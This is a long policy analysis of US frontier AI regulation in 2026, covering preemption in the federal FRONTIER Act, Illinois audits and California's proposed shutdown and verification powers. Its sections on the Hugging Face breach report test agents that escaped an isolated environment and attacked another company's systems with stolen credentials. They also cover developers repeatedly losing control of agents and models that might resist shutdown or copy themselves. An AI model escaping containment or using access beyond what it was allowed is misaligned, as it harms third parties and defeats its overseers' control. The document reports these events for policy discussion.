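The bill introduced in July dropped the June draft's three-year limit, but people have continued to confuse the two texts. Keith reported that at the December panel, Utah's Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year bar in the federal frontier bill, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He was probably thinking of the June draft. His objection is stronger against the July text, because its bar would last until Congress changed it.

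It is unclear which state obligations count as "new". If the word covers only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, the existing California, New York and Illinois frontier laws might survive. If it covers anything beyond what federal law requires, states might be able to enforce identical duties but not the Illinois law's extra audit checks. The sponsors intended broader preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three laws as targets of the clause. But a court would start with the statute's text, and the sponsors could avoid the dispute by naming the laws there or deleting "new".

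The bar on state laws in section 9(b) would protect developers of AI models of any size, but the federal duties that replace those laws would apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk disclosure from the maker of a smaller, specialized biology model, and the federal bill would not require one either. Newsom's veto message warned that smaller, specialized models could be dangerous. The bill lets federal officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

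The bar covers disclosure, audits and incident reporting, so it does not clearly reach a state ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Companies could argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. But as written, the bar most clearly displaces the duties that states already share, and leaves a much more controversial one open to dispute. Whistleblower protection also falls outside the three areas, so the California and Illinois rules on it would probably mostly survive.

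### The Illinois audit under a ceiling and a floor

If a federal law required developers to publish safety frameworks but did not require audits, its effect on Illinois would depend on the kind of preemption. A ceiling would bar Illinois from requiring its annual audit, because the audit goes beyond the federal rule. Illinois could keep the audit under a floor, and developers in every other state would have to meet the federal minimum.

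The FRONTIER Act includes an audit, so the practical difference would be smaller. Under section 9(b), as its sponsors understand it, the federal audit would replace Illinois's. Large developers would still have to hire an outside auditor every year, but that auditor would check only whether the developer followed its safety framework. A federal ceiling would remove Illinois's additional requirements that the auditor check the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risks and whether public statements were truthful.

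On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would replace the bar on state laws with a federal floor. According to Broadband Breakfast, the act would override state laws weaker than the federal law but leave in place those that protect the public more. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised the full text later, but it was still unpublished ten days afterward.

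Under that plan, Illinois could probably keep its wider audit, but it is less clear how courts would decide whether a state law is more protective. Illinois's audit covers more documents than the July bill's, but its penalties are lower. The audit would have a good chance of surviving if courts compared the laws one duty at a time, while the outcome would be harder to predict if they compared each law as a whole. A revised bill should specify which method to use, because otherwise the state laws that the floor is meant to preserve could face years of litigation.

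A federal floor would not necessarily require two separate audits. Illinois's federal-equivalence clause allows the state to accept a federal audit that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. If Congress widened the federal audit to match Illinois's, the state could approve it and developers could hire one auditor to meet both requirements. If Congress kept the narrower version, the same auditor might do the federal work first and then check the remaining Illinois duties. That would cost more than a single national audit but much less than two full audits.

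### Positions in December 2026

CCIA, the technology trade group, wants companies to follow one national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonized national approach. A federal floor would only partly satisfy him. It would raise California's reporting standard to the federal one, for example, but companies would still have to watch for stricter rules elsewhere. When the White House published its legislative framework in March, Schruers welcomed it but warned that overly restrictive rules might face legal challenges, Broadband Breakfast reported. CCIA could still find a uniform law too strict.

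The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants strong state protections to survive. Its executive director, Alan Butler, supports a federal law that matches the best of them, so he and Schruers disagree more about whether states may exceed a national standard than about its value. EPIC also objects to preemption without Congress. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where those laws conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

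Fiefia takes a position between them. He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, but he opposes a broad freeze on state legislation and signed the June letter from state lawmakers. His own bill dealt with catastrophic risks, which is in some tension with leaving them to the federal government. He may regard state action as a stopgap until Congress passes a law.

Each version of the FRONTIER Act would also affect his bill differently. Section 9(b) would block its requirements for safety plans and incident reports, but not for child protection plans. The bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's floor would replace that deadline with the federal one of 72 hours, but Utah could pass a shorter one.

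Supporters of preemption have been willing to narrow it. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but praised the July bill's narrower preemption and strong audit provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that preempting state AI laws will require compromise between the parties. The harder issue is whether that compromise should limit which subjects Congress takes from the states or how strict the states may be on those subjects. The July bill limits the subjects, and Trahan's outline also limits how strict the states may be.

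### Reasons for a federal law that do not depend on a patchwork

Even if all fifty states passed identical frontier laws, there would still be good reasons for Congress to act. One is the federal government's expertise in national security, which OpenAI cited in opposing SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive reports and license the organizations that assess the largest developers.

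Creating the office would not by itself supply the expertise. Butler questioned whether existing federal agencies have the knowledge and coordination to oversee AI, and he favored a more unified federal structure. The states could also share information with a capable federal agency without giving up their own laws. This argument therefore supports federal oversight more than a ceiling on state laws.

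Another reason is that a dangerous model can cause harm in every state at once. None of the three state frontier laws lets officials halt its release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside the company that developed it. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding based on current facts.

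Developers would also gain some protection from this power. They could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and challenge a final order in federal court. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) made a related case for legislation after the federal government intervened against an AI company. It criticized the government for improvising under legally doubtful powers, without due process for the company. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

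Fifty states could not easily coordinate a halt within hours, and a developer needs to know whose order to follow. These are strong reasons for a federal emergency power, and they might also justify preempting state orders that contradict a federal one. But they are not reasons to make Illinois give up an annual audit, because the audit would not interfere with the emergency power.

A federal law could also cover developers beyond the legal reach of the three states. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce. For now the gain would be modest, because the companies known to build frontier models serve customers in all three states. The gain would be larger if a developer did business only in other states, or if a foreign developer released a model that Americans could download. Collecting a penalty from a foreign company with no American assets would still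 be difficult.

All three arguments support federal duties, which a floor would provide. The best remaining argument for a ceiling is that the legislature of the strictest state could effectively decide what developers offer everywhere, which a floor would not prevent. This complaint is strongest against rules on training and release, so Congress could answer it by reserving those decisions to the federal government while letting states keep stricter rules on disclosure and audits. The July bill does nearly the opposite, because it expressly bars state rules on disclosure and audits but not state bans on release.

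### What would have to happen in Congress

If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

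Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a federal floor for AI rules through the House on their own, but they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In its March framework, his administration opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI broadly and called for preempting state laws that impose undue burdens, so he may object to the new office's powers and to letting stricter state laws stand.

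None of the three speakers at the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law in the near term. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass such a law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one within a year. Developers will probably have to comply with all three state laws before Congress decides whether to replace them.

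## Whether the shared template will last

California may soon move well beyond the rules the three states share. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet, but Governor Newsom has already asked California's legislature to let the state set safety standards for AI developers, license the organizations that test their models, and order a dangerous model shut down. None of the three frontier laws gives a state any of these powers.

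### The Hugging Face breach as a political event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

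OpenAI says it realized it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It later told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says this number is self-reported and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The breach injured nobody, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Advocates of tougher rules wanted California to cover such incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Their case became more urgent in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

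Some California members of Congress wanted federal action. Ro Khanna proposed making developers liable for illegal acts by their AI systems, and Ted Lieu asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to call lawmakers back to Washington. Johnson refused to rush, saying the country could lose the race to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

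Newsom told Politico that he had been working on a response since the breach, and that "the tendency of the Trump administration to do absolutely nothing" had spurred him on, according to California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026).

Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Only three states have a full frontier AI law, so at least 12 members of the coalition relied on other powers or on public pressure.

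### California's two laws on auditors

Newsom signed two bills in September that prepare for independent checks without requiring any. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system of independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety with the state's approval. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

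*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that SB 813 is voluntary for developers. By May 1, 2027, the state must publish its criteria for approving the organizations that do the assessments. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an assessment under the law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, so a developer that passes can use the result in its defense but may still lose. Under AB 1405, auditors must register from 2029, but developers don't have to hire one.

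The audit rules in California and Illinois differ but could complement each other. Illinois requires an annual audit from 2028 but does not license auditors. California doesn't require an audit but will approve auditors. A developer looking for an Illinois auditor could choose an organization that California has approved. That approval would be some evidence of the auditor's competence and might save the developer work.

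### What the November report proposes

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and recommend tougher ones by November 16. He asked how California could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, and a way to shut models down in an emergency. SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier, would have required a shutdown capability. He also wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including some like the recent hackings.

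The Government Operations Agency, a state department, wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from the state's emergency office and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced its release on November 18. The report's recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them. The main changes to California law would be these:

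| Subject | Current California law | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Optional, though large developers must disclose how far they used them | Licensed verifiers test models during training, development and deployment |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 48 hours, for a wider range of incidents |
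| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No duty on developers and no state power | Developers must show that they can shut models down, and the state can order it |
| AI that designs its successors | No limit | Developers disclose the computing they use for this work, and the state can limit it |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Contractors and former employees as well |

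State standards would change the shared template the most, because a developer could no longer comply with the law by using a weak framework of its own.

It is less clear who would have to meet the standards. The governor's announcement refers to "all AI companies", but *Каліфорнія запропонувала екстрено зупиняти небезпечні моделі ШІ*, UA.News' Ukrainian summary of an Anadolu news agency report, describes duties for large developers of frontier models. If the legislature covered every AI company, California would also abandon the thresholds the three states share.

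The licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. They could update the tests without a new statute, which partly answers the objection that AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

California would also supervise the verifiers more closely than Illinois supervises its auditors. The state could revoke a verifier's license, and the panel suggested that officials might assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose, CalMatters reported. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assigning verifiers would reduce that pressure, but the state would need enough expertise to match them with models.

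### A 48-hour deadline alongside the others

If California adopted the 48-hour deadline, a developer could still satisfy all three states with one incident report, but it would be harder to work out when to send it. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) gives the length of the proposed reporting period, but not whether the period would start when the developer discovers an incident, as it does now in California, or when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred, as in Illinois.

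If California kept its starting point, a developer that confirmed an incident at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, with no earlier signs, would have until Wednesday morning to report it in California and until Thursday morning in Illinois. But if the developer first had good reason to believe an incident had occurred at 3:00 p.m. on the previous Saturday, its Illinois deadline would be Tuesday afternoon, before California's. Neither state's rule would always be stricter. A cautious developer could satisfy both by reporting within 48 hours of its first reasonable belief.

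### Shutdown orders and limits on self-improvement

State officials could order a shutdown if they had convincing evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The state would step in only if the developer had the first chance to contain the danger and could not or would not do so.

An order would take effect immediately, before any court reviewed it. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it while the case was pending. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that dealt with the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each order, California's emergency office would investigate what had gone wrong.

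The "kill switch" power is more complicated than its name suggests. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a newspaper article from the United Arab Emirates, developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers. They might stop a training run, disable agents or restrict access to a model, and would shut everything down only as a last resort. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are difficult to disable, so an order to a developer could do little about copies already downloaded.

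The other new power concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap that amount. A cap would go further than anything in the three frontier laws because it would restrict how developers build models, including ones they never release.

These two powers also strengthen Frazier's complaint about the strictest state. If California ordered a developer to stop a training run or switch off a model, customers in every state could lose access, even though only Californians elected the officials who gave the order. Supporters can reply that the harm could cross state lines too, and that waiting for fifty states to agree would be dangerous.

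### Newsom's thirty days and Becerra's pledge

Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he left office. On November 23, he said his administration had drafted the legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. If they did not, he was confident his successor would finish the work, but he said it would take another "five, six months", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

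On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for the laws before they passed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report but did not name them. The new legislature was due to take office on December 7, about two weeks before his thirty days ran out. As of early December, lawmakers had not voted on any of the bills.

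Newsom preferred a special session, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was more likely to call one than he was, according to CalMatters. California bills usually take effect the following January. Moses noted that a bill passed in a regular session generally needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. Companies might therefore have many months to prepare even if the legislature acted early in 2027.

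Becerra's position became firmer over the autumn. In September, his campaign promised "firm guardrails" but would not say whether he would carry out Newsom's recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, he called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work with the legislature on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown authority. The pledge did not mention limits on self-improvement, so they may be less certain than the rest.

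Legislators also have their own proposals. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that some called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards at an October hearing. Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish their safety spending and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

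At least one major developer, Anthropic, is not opposing the general direction. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of Newsom's 2025 California report. He did not endorse the shutdown power or the cap on self-improvement in his statement.

### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

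States can also treat frontier developers differently without changing their frontier laws. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. He brought the case under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53's penalty clause.

Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also claims that unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out for a problem that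 every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

General laws like these apply to frontier developers in every state, but they differ from state to state. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reported that the claims included deceptive trade practices, public nuisance, negligence and strict liability, which can make a company responsible for harm without proof that it was careless. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times the $2,500 that California is seeking from each defendant. Florida has no frontier law, and its suit predates the Hugging Face breach.

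The penalties also work differently from those in the frontier laws. California would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant, at $2,500 each, to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state might easily reach 400 if a court counted every misleading statement separately, but if the court treated the whole attack as one violation, the penalty would be trivial for OpenAI. The order to change its practices could matter much more.

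Such orders could produce the patchwork that the three statutes have mostly avoided. A California judge might require a particular kind of monitoring during cyber tests, and a judge in another state might require something else. A developer would also have less warning than under a frontier law, because a court would decide after the event whether its safeguards had been adequate.

Repealing the frontier laws would not remove this risk, and neither would the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, which lets states keep enforcing general laws. More precise statutes might reduce it if courts treated compliance as evidence of reasonable care, as SB 813 allows.

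### Other states follow California upward

In the first of three possible futures, California passes tougher rules and other states copy them, as New York and Illinois copied SB 53. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz predicted something like this when Newsom signed SB 53. He said the law's "biggest danger" was that it set a precedent for more states, rather than Congress, to lead on AI, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

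There are some early signs that the template could change. Utah lawmakers are considering adding mandatory audits to Doug Fiefia's returning bill. In November, Democrats made gains in state governments and took over the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, Lau and colleagues reported. New York's AI office can already add some reporting requirements without a new law. Because Hochul wants a common benchmark, New York might also tighten its law if California tightened its own.

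Audits would probably spread more easily than the rest of California's plan, because Illinois already requires them and OpenAI wants other states to do the same. Shutdown orders and caps on self-improvement have no comparable record of support.

Even if other states did follow, they would take time. Hochul signed New York's rewrite about six months after Newsom signed SB 53, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law about nine months after Newsom did. At that pace, no other state would match a California law from early 2027 for most of that year, so the three states' laws would probably differ temporarily.

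### California moves alone

In the second future, that gap becomes permanent. The governor's office calls the November plan a "distinctive model", and CalMatters reported in September that California was one of the few states trying to prevent catastrophic harm from AI.

Other states may also have less reason to copy a shutdown power than they did a disclosure rule. If California stopped a dangerous model at its source, people in Ohio would be safer even if Ohio did nothing. California is also well placed to enforce an order, since its governor's office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. A second state's power would be useful mainly if California failed to act.

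Federal pressure could separate the states further. Moses expects resistance to any binding requirement because the Justice Department's task force is targeting California's AI laws. Other governors might let California fight that case before taking the same risk. If California lost, its law might return to something close to the present template.

Developers would probably follow many of California's new standards nationally, because keeping a less carefully tested model for other states would make little commercial sense. Companies might therefore act the same way in every state even though the laws would differ. This would be a California effect that didn't require other legislatures to copy California's law.

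### Congress fixes one level

Congress could instead decide how strict the rules should be everywhere. Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) found that the draft borrowed language from California's recent laws. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., whereas California's proposed order would take effect before a judge saw it.

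On November 30, Amodei published a broader outline for legislation. It would let the government block unsafe models and might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar thinks this is too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members.

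These are signs of interest in Congress, but its members do not yet agree on how strict a law should be. Lori Trahan has proposed a federal floor, which would still let California go further. Only a ceiling would hold states to the same level of strictness. The July bill's ceiling would probably preempt California's reporting deadline and verification rules, but whether it would also preempt the state's shutdown power is open to dispute.

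### Whether tightening makes a patchwork

The second future would come closest to what the patchwork warning predicted. The differences between California's law and those of New York and Illinois, now limited to an audit and some paperwork, would become substantive. Developers would still face one demanding state and a group of milder ones, rather than the fifty different sets of rules critics warned about.

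State standards would also make a true conflict more likely. Under the present template, developers choose their own safety methods, so two states are very unlikely to require incompatible ones. But if California required developers to give outside verifiers a copy of a model's weights, for example, and another state, for security reasons, banned sending weights outside the company, a developer could not obey both. Both rules are hypothetical. Legislatures could avoid the problem by requiring a level of safety and letting developers choose how to reach it.

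If other states followed California in tightening their rules, the laws would form a patchwork mainly because they kept changing. A developer that planned for a 15-day deadline in January 2026 has to meet a 72-hour one from January 2027 and could soon face one of 48 hours. Each change requires new procedures and training. But California could impose the same series of deadlines even if it were the only state with a frontier law, and Congress could do so nationally. The extra burden of having several state laws comes from the months when some states have changed their rules and others have not.

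If Congress imposed a ceiling first, the prediction would remain untested. Supporters of preemption could say they had prevented a patchwork, and opponents could point out that the states had been converging when Congress stopped them.
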